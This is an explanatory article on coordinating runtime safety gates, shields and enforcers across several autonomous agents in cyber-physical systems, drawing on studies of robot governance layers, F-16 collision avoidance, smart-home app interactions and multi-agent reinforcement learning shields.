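# Coordinating Safety Gates Across Multiple Autonomous Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems

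## What a safety gate does for one agent, and what it cannot see

A safety gate checks an action that a machine proposes during operation, before the action takes effect. The gate can allow, alter or refuse the action, or escalate it by passing the decision to a person or some other higher authority. Coordinating safety gates means arranging several of them so that machines sharing a floor, a power supply, a budget or a human supervisor stay safe as a group. Control engineers have built such gates for aircraft and robots over several decades, and developers of software that runs on language models have more recently begun to build them too.

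An agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with some independence, such as a warehouse robot or a program that places orders with suppliers. Many agents work inside cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on physical equipment. Mistakes there are harder to undo than mistakes that affect only files, because restoring a backup can't reverse physical damage, such as from a dropped load.

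The problems with using safety gates in a group of agents come from assumptions built into single-agent gates.

### One action, followed through a gate

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives a full design for such a gate, which splits the system into three parts. The agent interprets a goal and proposes an action. A capability package, such as "grasp object", holds the code for an action and a machine-readable list of its preconditions, required permissions, risk level and reversal method. The governance layer, which is the gate, decides whether the proposed action may run now. Designers often put safety rules inside the agent's prompt or control loop instead, but Qin and colleagues object that such rules are hard to audit and hard to adapt when the same agent moves from a simulator to a real robot, or from an empty room to one with people in it.

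Their worked example is a robot arm on a wheeled base, instructed to fetch an object from a shared workspace. The agent breaks the job into driving, locating, grasping and carrying, and proposes each as a request to use one capability with particular settings. The gate first runs an admission check, which determines whether the capability may run at all in this environment. It then checks the request itself against policy and the sensed state of the workspace. The gate allows driving and locating unchanged, but lowers the force and speed of the grasp because people are nearby. It would have refused a request to enter a forbidden zone, and would have referred a high-risk request without the necessary approval to a human.

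Checking continues once the arm starts to move. A monitor compares the robot's signals with the policy, and pauses the motion and escalates when somebody steps close to the arm. Motion resumes once the person has moved away. If the grip later proves unstable, a recovery routine repositions the arm. Such a routine is called a fallback. It is simpler than the task and ready to take over when the gate refuses or stops a command. At the end, the gate records the proposal, verdicts, alerts, interventions and outcome, and the agent uses that record to plan its next step.

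All this depends on commands having no way to bypass the gate. In Qin and colleagues' design, the robot's controllers accept commands only from the governance layer. This makes it easy to prove that every executed command has passed both checks, but the proof holds only if the controllers are actually connected that way. They also audited 240,000 logged decisions from their simulations and found no command under their framework that had skipped a check. If the gate crashes, the system halts everything by default, which they concede can cause other failures in time-critical work.

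### How well the single-agent gate did in simulation

Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 randomized trials, 200 for each of five random seeds, with a simulated arm on a mobile base. In half the trials the agent attempted something unauthorized, and in the rest they introduced one of six violations during the run, such as excess force, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming too close. They compared their framework with five baselines: no gate, fixed rules checked before execution, safety checks inside each capability, and their own reconstructions of two published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard. AutoRT screens a robot's proposed tasks against a written "constitution", and RoboGuard checks a robot's plan in two stages before the robot carries it out.

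| Method | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Violations that continued unsafely | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside capabilities | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
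| Governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

An earlier version of the paper, which used three baselines, reported 91.4% recovery. In both versions, every recovery by the governance layer stayed within policy.

The interception figure is the same for three of the methods, so it does not distinguish the new framework from filters that stop checking once the action begins. The figure also comes from a simulation that draws a clean line between authorized and unauthorized actions. Qin and colleagues give this as the reason the gate never blocked a legitimate request, and they expect false refusals in practice. The methods differ more after the action has started, when conditions drift from those the gate approved.

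Those differences also need careful interpretation. The simulated monitor detects each violation with a probability that the experimenters set for each of four environments, from 0.3 to 0.9, rather than by recognizing danger from sensor data. Those settings average 0.60 and the measured detection rate is 61.3%, so the result mostly reflects the settings. The 22.2% of violations reported as continuing also looks somewhat low. Detected and continuing violations add up to 100% for the baseline with checks inside capabilities but only 83.5% for the governance layer, so about one violation in six is counted as neither. The likely reason is that the monitor ignores human proximity outside the environment meant for people. Proximity monitoring switches on above a sensitivity of 0.7, and when the experimenters varied the sensitivity, the total was 79.6% at every setting up to 0.6 and 96.4% from 0.8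 upwards. Counted the baseline's way, 38.7% of violations would have continued, which is still a large improvement on 100%.

The test of human oversight was narrower. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but the experimenters drew the approvals at random, so the test did not measure how well a supervisor would judge requests. Qin and colleagues also limit the paper to a single autonomous agent and name resource sharing among several agents as the next step.

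### Runtime assurance, and a gate that has saved pilots

Control engineers call the same general idea runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which may be a human pilot or a neural network that nobody can fully verify, and a simpler mechanism that overrides it when safety requires. The mechanism works from the system's state and the proposed command, regardless of what produced the command, so its designers can verify it once and let others change the primary controller.

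Their account of the word "safe" matters for everything that follows. Take a car heading for a wall. The constraint set contains every state that obeys the rule at this moment, which is to say every state in which the car has not yet hit the wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set. The safe set is smaller: it contains only states from which the car can go on obeying the rule. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest braking available, the car is safe when

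*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

More generally, a safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside, as long as a given controller is running. For the car, that controller is the fallback, full braking. The safe set therefore depends on the particular machine and its fallback, and weaker brakes shrink it.

The mechanism can switch entirely to the fallback when a command would take the system out of the safe set, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. Alternatively, it can act as a safety filter, which solves a small optimization problem at each step and outputs the safe command closest to the one proposed.

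The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a switching gate of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now and compares that path with stored terrain data. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. An undated page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system,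 gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and it must act so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Auto GCAS can rely on a database for the position of the ground, but not for other aircraft, which move. It monitors only the threat from the ground, yet midair collisions make up about 24% of F-16 losses, according to the laboratory's public affairs writer Whitney Wetsig in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. In 2017, the laboratory flight-tested a system that covers both dangers. When Wetsig wrote, with further tests due in the summer of 2022, the avoidance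 algorithms were ready, but the system was not yet in service because it lacked a suitable encrypted data link for aircraft to share their location, speed and altitude.

### Three assumptions that a second agent breaks

Suppose a factory puts two robot arms at one bench. They share a supply that can deliver 5 kilowatts and one human supervisor. Each arm has its own gate, and each gate works perfectly when its arm is alone. (The cell is an invention, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.)

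Each gate is designed as if the safety of a movement depended only on its own arm. Suppose each arm moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so that by the formula for the car it stops within 10 centimetres. The left gate treats the right arm as a stationary obstacle and accepts a gap of 15 centimetres. The right gate does the same. If the arms are moving towards each other, they need 20 centimetres to stop, so they collide while braking even though both gates calculated correctly. Safety depends on the joint action, the combination of what both arms do at the same moment. A cautious designer could make both gates require 20 centimetres, which would prevent this collision but reduce the working space. This works only because the designer has built information about each arm's speed and brakes into the other arm's gate.

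Each gate also assumes that the facts it checked will still hold when the action takes effect. With one arm in the cell this is often reasonable, because little else moves in the time the checks take. In simulation, Qin and colleagues measured about half a microsecond for the two checks that precede execution, and they estimate 100 to 500 microseconds of messaging for each call on a real robot. A second arm, however, keeps changing the cell. Suppose the left gate escalates a heavy lift across the bench, and the supervisor sees the right arm parked and approves. The left arm takes twenty seconds to fetch the part, and by then the right arm has moved out, which its own gate rightly allowed. The left gate finds a genuine approval on file and lets the part swing over the right arm, which the supervisor thought was still parked. Runtime assurance designs may include a monitor for stale sensor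 signals, as Hobbs and colleagues describe, but it would not catch this problem, because the sensor readings are fresh and only the approval is out of date. Such stale authorizations also occur with no human involved, when agents draw on a common budget or stock.

The remaining assumption is that individually permitted actions are harmless in combination. Suppose each gate caps its arm at 3 kilowatts, well within what the supply can deliver. If both arms lift at once and draw 2.8 kilowatts each, the 5.6 kilowatt total makes the supply cut out, and both arms lose power with their loads in the air. This can happen without a prior collision or an outdated approval. Giving both gates a meter on the supply would not be enough to prevent it, because both could read 5 kilowatts free at the same instant and each approve a lift.

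The supervisor's attention runs out in the same way. If each gate escalates one request a minute and each request takes 40 seconds to judge, a supervisor with one arm has 20 seconds to spare every minute. A second arm raises the work to 80 seconds per minute, so the queue grows throughout the shift. Meanwhile, a paused arm stays above the bench, possibly in the space that the other arm's fallback needs.

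For two arms under a common controller, the right remedy is probably to treat the cell as one machine and build one gate for it. This gets harder as the group grows, because each new arm adds its joints to the calculation. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods for working out safe sets in advance scale poorly to complex systems and can greatly underestimate how large those sets are. A single gate also needs someone with authority over all the machines, which is missing when, for example, two delivery companies run robots on the same pavement with no common controller.

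## How one agent's permitted action makes another's unsafe

The conflict between the two robot arms is an example of what software engineers call the feature interaction problem, which they first studied in telephone exchanges. A feature is a separately developed part of a system that does one job. Call waiting and call forwarding are the standard example. When a call arrives at a busy line, call waiting plays a tone to the subscriber, while call forwarding sends the caller to another number. Each works alone, but if a subscriber has both, the exchange receives two incompatible instructions for the same event.

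*Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that two braking features in Toyota vehicles interacted unexpectedly and contributed to incidents of unintended acceleration. Checking every combination of features in advance soon becomes impractical because the number of contexts to consider grows exponentially with the number of features, as Joanne Atlee of the University of Waterloo explains. Ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

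Agents interfere with one another when one agent's action changes whether another's is safe or possible. The features in a car can interfere in this way, but the manufacturer has access to all of them. Robots and programs that meet in a building or on a street interfere in much the same ways, even though they may have no common owner.

### Five paths of interference

Many documented cases come from smart homes, where small apps by different developers control devices in the same rooms. Most of these apps wait for one event and then command one device. They have far less freedom than a robot that plans its own work, but they act without anyone's approval.

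Two agents may push the same physical variable in opposite directions. In a simulated home that Celik, Tan and McDaniel built for *IOTGUARD* (2019), one app turned on the heater and another turned on the air conditioner at the same temperature. The researchers tested the apps with the full range of settings that the devices support, so whether this happens in a real home depends on the thresholds its owner picks.

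Agents also compete for limited resources. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone carrying a donated organ between hospitals when turbulence starts to drain its battery. The route planner keeps using charge to arrive in time, while a safe-landing feature needs the same charge to reach the nearest land. The arms that overloaded a 5-kilowatt supply competed in the same way, as do purchasing agents that share a budget.

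One agent's output can trigger another agent's rule. Celik and colleagues wrote flawed test apps in which a smoke alarm turned on the lights, the lights put the house into "home" mode, and home mode locked the door. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they could trap people in a fire.

Every link in that chain is a software event, so anyone who read all three programs could find it. Other links are purely physical and occur when one agent changes what another senses. Ozmen, Li and colleagues, in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2022), studied a real house in which an app starts a robot vacuum after the owner has left. The vacuum sets off a motion sensor, which makes another app, meant to let the owner in, unlock the patio door. A gate on the vacuum could check every movement for collisions and find nothing wrong.

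Finally, two gates can issue contradictory corrections. Celik and colleagues describe one policy that keeps a sprinkler's water valve open while there is smoke and another that keeps the water off when a sensor detects moisture. A working sprinkler wets the floor, so obeying the first policy can trigger the second.

### How many risky chains the smart-home studies found

The number of hidden links researchers find in a home depends heavily on how they look. In *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, Ding and Hu (2018) examined 185 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. Their tool, IoTMon, could extract triggers and actions from the code of 135 of them. It then used the wording of each app's description to identify the physical channel, such as temperature, motion or smoke. When one app's action and another's trigger shared a channel, IoTMon joined them into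 a chain.

This produced 162 distinct chains. IoTMon ranked them by how much each differed from anything a single official app does, on the assumption that unfamiliar combinations carry more risk. It flagged 48, and Ding and Hu checked these by hand and judged 37 to be risky.

These chains are possibilities, and some are unlikely. The top-ranked one depends on a heater that is connected to a smart switch and can give off smoke. Ding and Hu's abstract describes all 162 chains as running through physical surroundings, but three of the ten highest-ranked pass only through shared software settings such as the time or the house's mode. In the later *IoTSafe* study, Ding, Hu and Cheng tested real devices as well as code and found that 39 of 130 potential physical interactions were real.

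Ozmen and colleagues relied more on measurement. Their house had 14 controllable devices, six sensors and 39 apps, and they spent about 30 minutes on each device recording its effect on the sensors. Their tool, IoTSeer, used these recordings to model each command's physical effect, including how it fades with distance. It then combined the models and searched for start times at which the apps together would break a policy. It found 16 violations, all of which the researchers reproduced in the house. Three of them needed several machines running at once. The air conditioner, washer and dryer were together loud enough to set off a sound sensor, which made other apps turn on the lights and television and call the owner.

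According to Ozmen and colleagues, earlier tools would have found at most two of the 16 violations. This comparison somewhat overstates IoTSeer's advantage, because the gap comes largely from its broader definition of a violation. Fourteen of the violations break a kind of policy that IoTSeer introduced, under which an app should not respond to an effect that its user never intended. For example, a vacuum cleaner's motion should not unlock a door. The other two, which are the ones earlier tools could find, break more conventional policies about what devices may do. The broader definition does seem right for safety, since a burglar can use the unlocked door whatever its owner intended.

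IoTGuard, which Celik and colleagues built, gates apps' actions while the apps run. It rewrites each app to send its next action to a server and wait for approval or rejection. The server keeps a joint record of which apps have triggered which others and checks the action against a list of policies. In the smoke example, IoTGuard blocked the app that would have locked the door. In a simulated home with 35 SmartThings apps and 30 rules from IFTTT, a web service that links events to actions, it blocked 16 device states in 11 apps. It added 17.3% to the running time for a single app and 19.8% for five interacting apps.

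A gate like this can monitor several apps at once, but it still needs a way to resolve contradictions among its own policies. For the sprinkler, IoTGuard requires the user to choose in advance which action to block. If the user hasn't chosen, IoTGuard either applies the first matching policy or prompts the user, and Celik and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt works only if someone is awake to answer it.

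### When no command satisfies both gates

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have precisely defined this kind of contradiction. They call each gate an enforcer. An enforcer has a set of safe actions for every state of the machine, and if a proposed command is not in the set, it substitutes one that is. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niz, Andersson and Moreno use an enforcer to keep a drone inside a virtual fence.

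*Combining Symbolic Runtime Enforcers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Chaki, 2017) considers several enforcers acting on one system. A command is then safe only if every enforcer allows it, and the enforcers conflict when there is no command they all allow.

Suppose a delivery vehicle has a top speed of 5 metres per second. Enforcer A requires at least 3 metres per second because another vehicle is close behind. Enforcer B allows at most 2 because there are people ahead. For the speed *v*, the safe sets are

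A: 3 ≤ *v* ≤ 5

B: 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 2

and they do not overlap. Now let the vehicle's planner propose 2.5. If the command goes through A first, A raises it to 3, then B lowers it to 2, and the vehicle does 2. With the gates in the opposite order, it does 3. Whoever wired the gates together has given one of them priority, possibly without noticing.

### What priority, weakening and search each give up

Andersson, de Niz and Moreno (2019) rank enforcers explicitly in *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. Their algorithm looks for a command that every enforcer accepts. If none exists, it drops the lowest-ranked enforcer and tries again. They tested it on two small drones that people flew with game controllers. One enforcer was meant to keep the drones inside a virtual fence, and another to keep them apart. As one drone approached, the separation enforcer pushed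 the other away. When the fence enforcer ranked higher, the pushed drone stopped at the fence and the two came too close. Reversing the ranking let the pushed drone fly through the fence.

Fixed priority therefore makes the result predictable by dropping the lower-ranked rule completely. The algorithm can also drop more rules than it needs to. Suppose the example has a third and lowest-ranked enforcer, C, which allows at most 4 metres per second. A and C are compatible, since both accept speeds from 3 to 4. But the algorithm drops C first, finds that A and B still conflict, and drops B. Only A remains, so a proposed speed of 5 passes and breaks C's rule unnecessarily.

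Some designers use a fixed strategy instead of a ranking, such as always taking the slowest proposed speed. Gafford and colleagues object that slowing down is sometimes dangerous, for instance when another vehicle is following too closely, which is the situation enforcer A is designed to handle.

Chu and colleagues' method can weaken both rules. An engineer writes each rule in two versions, the original and the weakest acceptable one. When no possible future behaviour satisfies both originals, a solver uses a model of the surroundings to find compatible actions and weakened rules, keeping the total weakening as small as possible. If A may drop to 2 metres per second and B may rise to 2.5, any speed from 2 to 2.5 becomes available. Each of those speeds requires the same total weakening, 1 metre per second, because moving closer to one rule's original limit means moving equally far from the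 other's. Minimizing the total therefore does not favour the people ahead over the vehicle behind, and an engineer who wants to protect the people more has to specify that separately.

They tested the method in simulation on the organ drone and on a surveillance drone being chased by another drone. The surveillance drone had to stay more than 10 metres from its chaser, but the method could weaken this to 2 metres. They compared weakening with fixed priority in 25 random scenarios for each drone. They scored the flights by robustness, the margin by which behaviour meets a rule. For example, if the minimum altitude is 5 metres, a drone flying at 10 metres scores 5 and one at 3 metres scores −2. Averaged over both rules, weakening scored higher than priority for both drones, although both methods had negative averages for the organ drone.

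Chu and colleagues had expected weakening to protect the minimum rules better than priority does, but the worst cases did not support this. In one chase, the surveillance drone reached a position from which it could not avoid the boundary. No permitted weakening helped, so the method fell back on choosing one of the two original commands. Its worst score on the boundary rule was −22.26, compared with −46.26 under priority. Chu and colleagues conclude that priority may be better for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss is unacceptable. Weakening reduces the safety margin, so it makes sense only where the original rule had more margin than it needed.

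The solver also took time, about 0.28 seconds on average, which fitted within the drone's half-second control cycle. That average does not guarantee that every run will finish in time, and even in 0.28 seconds a chaser closing at 8 metres per second would cover more than 2 metres. De Niz and colleagues never obtained a guaranteed maximum running time for their own solver-based enforcers, so they added a small verified routine that makes the drone hover if no answer has arrived by just before the deadline.

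Gafford and colleagues search for a new command, which can help when two commands conflict but their purposes are compatible. In their example, an enforcer for the boundary would turn a drone back towards its pursuer, while an enforcer for the pursuer would send it towards the boundary. A different turn might evade the pursuer and keep the drone inside. Their method generates many candidate commands, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one with the best robustness. In simulations with four safety features, they report that it avoided violations better than existing methods and made the drone fly more smoothly.

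In the speed example, a search over speeds alone would find no solution. But if A's real purpose is to keep a gap to the vehicle behind, a search that also covers steering might find that A can do this by steering aside at 2 metres per second. This works only if the engineers have written down the purpose as well as the speed limit. The search also gives up certainty, because its choice depends on the accuracy of the model that predicts the outcomes, and the best candidate may still break a rule.

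### What a designer can find in advance

All these methods assume that one component has every gate's rules. A designer who also has a complete list of the machines and programs can find many problems before anything runs, by calculating whether safe sets overlap and tracing software chains in the code. The easiest test, which both drone studies use, flags any two features that try to set the same actuator to different values. It would miss the interaction between the vacuum cleaner and the patio door, which share no actuator.

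Findings about physical links also go out of date. When Ozmen and colleagues moved the television and two sensors, three of the physical channels behind the original violations disappeared and two new ones appeared, even though the code had not changed. Their tool can repeat the analysis after such a move if someone gives it the new layout or it can estimate the distances well enough.

Reading the code works for these apps because the code specifies each trigger and action. It would probably reveal much less about an agent driven by a language model. The code shows which tools such an agent can call, but the agent decides when and in what order to call them as it runs.

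Agents from different owners may first meet while they are already running, and no designer may have seen both. Gharib, Lollini and colleagues (2020), in *Governance & Autonomy*, propose that systems which operate together should have governance rules that settle who may monitor, warn or control whom. In their example of overtaking on a two-lane road, a driver-assistance system leaves the driver alone in clear conditions, warns in poor visibility, and takes control if the manoeuvre is unsafe. They present this as a conceptual model and have not tested it on the road. The model also requires somebody with the authority to set rules for everyone involved, and the two delivery companies sharing a pavement have no such authority over them. Neither robot's gate can rely on the other robot giving way unless the companies have agreed beforehand what each robot must do.

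## Splitting a joint safety rule into permissions for each agent

Suppose the two delivery companies do agree beforehand on what each robot may do. In the simplest agreement, each robot gets its own list of permitted actions, and its gate enforces that list without consulting anyone. This kind of gate, called a shield, removes unsafe options from a finite list of actions. Many rules about joint actions can't be split into separate lists without also forbidding some safe behaviour, and sometimes the split leaves a robot with no permitted actions.

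### Why the safe combinations do not split

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the smallest case. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the joint actions (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, but (1,1) is not. The two robot arms on a 5-kilowatt supply fit this pattern if 1 means lifting, since either arm may lift but not both at once.

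If each agent chooses independently from its own list of permitted actions, any action on the first list can occur together with any action on the second. The set of all these pairs is called the Cartesian product of the two lists. Allowing both (1,0) and (0,1) requires 1 to be on both lists, so the product also contains (1,1), the overload. Therefore, no pair of lists produces exactly the three safe joint actions.

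A designer can fall back on two schemes that are more restrictive than the joint rule. Under unilateral permission, each agent may do only what is safe whatever the other does. Neither agent may choose 1, because the other might choose 1 too, so only (0,0) remains and neither arm ever lifts. Under fixed permission, the first agent may choose 0 or 1 and the second may choose only 0. This allows (0,0) and (1,0), but the second arm never lifts.

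As the number of agents grows, splitting the rule excludes a larger share of the safe joint actions. If at most two of four machines may run at once, 11 of the 16 possible joint actions are safe: one with no machine running, four with one running and six with two running. A fixed permission for two named machines keeps 4 of the 11. No other set of independent permissions keeps more, because at most two machines can be permitted to run. Unilateral permission keeps only 1, since any machine that starts might be the third. With ten machines and a limit of five, 638 of the 1,024 joint actions are safe, and a fixed permission keeps 32.

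These counts measure lost freedom, but no work is lost under the fixed permission if the two named machines have all the jobs. Adalat and colleagues also warn against judging a shield by the length of its lists, because a long list may hold many useless actions and lack the one valuable combination. The lists can also change over time. Machines 1 and 2 could have permission in even minutes and machines 3 and 4 in odd ones, if their clocks agree and every run ends within its minute. Every machine then gets a turn, though the lists still allow only 4 of the 11 at any moment.

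### One shield for everyone, or one for each neighbourhood

Most multi-agent shields come from research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. An alternative to a shield is to penalize collisions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested increasingly large penalties on two agents in four small grid maps. Agents that learned independently still collided, and in two maps they stopped trying to reach their targets in order to avoid the penalty.

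ElSayed-Aly and colleagues then built a central shield, which receives every agent's state and proposed action. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) calls this post-shielding. The lists above are a form of pre-shielding, which restricts an agent's choices before it picks one.

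The designers compute the central shield in advance from a coarse finite model of the environment. A program treats the model as a game between the agents and their surroundings, and finds the safe set, which contains the states from which the agents can always prevent a violation, whatever the surroundings do. In the four maps, a learning method that takes the other agent into account only when necessary averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions without a shield and none with one. It also earned more reward with the shield in three of them.

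A central shield sees what every machine proposes, so it can in principle allow all 11 safe joint actions of the four machines. But it needs a working link to every agent at every step, and the computation needed to build it in advance grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues failed to compute a central shield for more than two agents in these maps.

Their second design, factored shielding, gives each region of the map, such as a block of three by three cells, its own shield. The designers compute every regional shield in advance for a limited number of agents. Each agent then communicates only with the shield of its region, except at borders, where it asks to leave one shield and join the next. It stays where it is unless both shields accept. In a simulated navigation task with four agents, too many for a central shield, agents with factored shields had no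 collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, they had about 207 in one layout and 14,419 in another.

The borders slow the agents down. In the four grid maps, agents needed 4% to 17% more steps under regional shields than under a central one, and in one map their average reward fell by almost half.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removed the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next *k* steps. Shields merge when agents come close and split again when they part. Apart from the model of the environment, the system computes almost everything while the agents are moving. On grid maps with four agents, this method avoided collisions and took fewer steps than regional shields did.

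The algorithm groups the agents by position at every step, so some component has to know where they all are. If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into one central shield and the exponential computation returns, just when a quick answer probably matters most. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) objects that a lookahead of *k* steps does not guarantee safety afterwards. For example, a car that is bound to hit a wall in eleven steps passes a ten-step check.

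This weakness did not show up in tests where the shields had the correct model. With 12 agents, the shielded teams had no collisions in two simulated tasks, while the same learning method with only a safety penalty averaged 38.2 and 43.5 collisions. When the system had to learn its model from experience, the reported safety rate fell but stayed above 90%. (The printed formula for this rate counts the steps with a collision, presumably a slip for the steps without one.) Xiao and colleagues also removed the agents' brake action for this test, so the learned model may not be the only reason for the drop.

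### Lists that need no messages

All these designs need communication while the agents run. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes that requirement by converting a central shield into local ones in advance. According to Adalat and colleagues, the method starts in each situation from one joint action known to be safe. It then adds actions to the agents' lists of permitted actions, keeping an addition only if every combination is still safe and the agents can still tell which state the shield is in.

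For the four machines, the method could start with all of them off. It would add "run" to the first machine's list and then to the second's, but have to reject it for the third and fourth. The result is the fixed permission with 4 joint actions. The order in which the program tries the additions determines which machines may run. Melcer and colleagues found that, in several tasks, agents with these local shields performed about as well as agents with a central shield. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in training or evaluation, compared with thousands in training without a shield.

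Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that earlier multi-agent shields worked only where all agents observe the same information. Robots in a warehouse, for example, rarely do. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent a shield that keeps a record of which situations are consistent with the agent's observations so far, and permits an action only if it is acceptable in all of them.

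Memory can partly make up for what agents can't observe. In one of Yang and Yoshida's examples, two agents see nothing but start from a known position. A shield that relies only on current observations can't help them, because the observations never change. Yang and Yoshida's shields use memory to follow a timetable of three safe states, one per step, which brings both agents to their targets without a collision.

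Yang and Yoshida also tested agents that picked at random from the actions the shield permitted. With two agents on a four-by-four grid with nine blocked cells, 72.7% of unshielded runs ended in a collision, but none did with either of two shields. The cautious shield mostly made the agents stand still, and both agents reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. The permissive shield raised this to 92.9% when the agents could see two cells around them. When they could see nothing, the success rate fell to 29.5%, and in 32.5% of runs the shield reached a point where it could not guarantee that any action was safe. With three agents that could see one cell around them, this happened in 41.4% of runs. They count these failures separately from collisions, so the collision rate of zero does not show what a real robot should do at that point.

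### Promises in a fixed order

Each agent's list of permitted actions becomes longer if the agent can rely on something about the others. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which software engineers use to prove large systems correct piece by piece, formalises this reliance. Each component guarantees some behaviour of its own, assuming that other components behave in a stated way. The proof of the whole system must then show that every assumption is covered by some component's guarantee.

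Brorholt and colleagues used this to build shields for a line of cars. The front car drives unpredictably, and each car behind it must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car ahead. Cars that touch stop and lose control. A car in the middle can't guarantee its gap by itself, because the car behind may hit it and leave it unable to react to the one ahead. Unilateral permission fails here because no action is safe against everything the car behind might do.

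The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so it needs no assumption. Its shield guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead, which makes that car's assumption true, and so on up the line. A program computes each shield in advance from the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The cars send no messages while driving.

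Because each shield covers only those three quantities, it takes little computation. For three cars and a maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. Since the cars were alike, one shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, could be used for a line of ten cars.

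By one measure, the shielded cars kept larger gaps than necessary. The test scored each team on the sum of the gaps, where lower was better, and the best shielded team scored 26,435, compared with 16,854 for the best unshielded team. The unshielded cars scored lower by driving very close together and risking a crash, so some of the difference comes from the safety rule itself rather than from splitting it.

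The method also worked in a simulated chemical plant, where ten storage units pass material to one another and two of them supply customers. One of those two could not be guaranteed to meet its customer's demand unless the units upstream were guaranteed not to run dry. With these guarantees, the shields took less than a second to compute.

Brorholt and colleagues wrote all the guarantees by hand and call finding them "an art". They also had to order them so that no agent relies on a later agent's guarantee. A line of cars has a natural order of this kind, unlike robots that meet head-on.

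### When each promise depends on the other

In a hypothetical example, two carts roll towards each other on a single track. Each moves one cell per step, and a cart that receives a brake command rolls one more cell before it stops. The safety rule requires at least one free cell between them. While both carts roll, the gap shrinks by two cells per step.

At a gap of four cells, only one cart needs to brake. If cart B brakes, it is stationary after this step and the gap is two. Cart A then brakes, rolls one more cell, and stops with one cell free. The same holds if A brakes first and B second. Suppose instead that each shield relies on a proof that its own cart may roll on, assuming that the other brakes. Both proofs are valid, so both carts roll on. The gap is then two with both carts moving, and the next step closes it even if both brake.

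Neither cart has broken its promise, because each promise was conditional and neither condition came true. "A is safe if B is" and "B is safe if A is" are both true when neither is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore avoid circular reasoning, which they describe as generally unsound. Putting the promises in order doesn't help if each cart promises to keep a cell free, because a stationary cart can't stop the other from running into it.

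A designer could remove the circularity by hand, for example by making B promise to always brake at a gap of four. Adalat and colleagues instead use a program to check all the promises together. They call the set of promises, one for each agent, a contract. The program first verifies that the promises together imply the joint safety rule. It then has to establish that the agents can keep them.

For this it lists every situation, meaning each state of the environment combined with a record of how each promise stands. It then works through the list repeatedly:

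*W*₀ = all situations

*W*ₖ₊₁ = the situations without a broken promise in which the program can give every agent a non-empty list of actions, such that every combination leads into *W*ₖ

Each pass may remove situations that an earlier pass had counted as safe destinations, so the program repeats until a pass removes nothing and the set has reached a fixed point. The program certifies the contract if this final set contains the starting situation.

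For the carts, the program first removes the situations with no free cell. It then removes those that make a violation inevitable: both carts moving with one or two cells free, and one cart moving with one cell free. The next pass removes nothing. With three cells free, both carts must brake. With four, one cart may choose and the other must brake. With five or more, both may choose.

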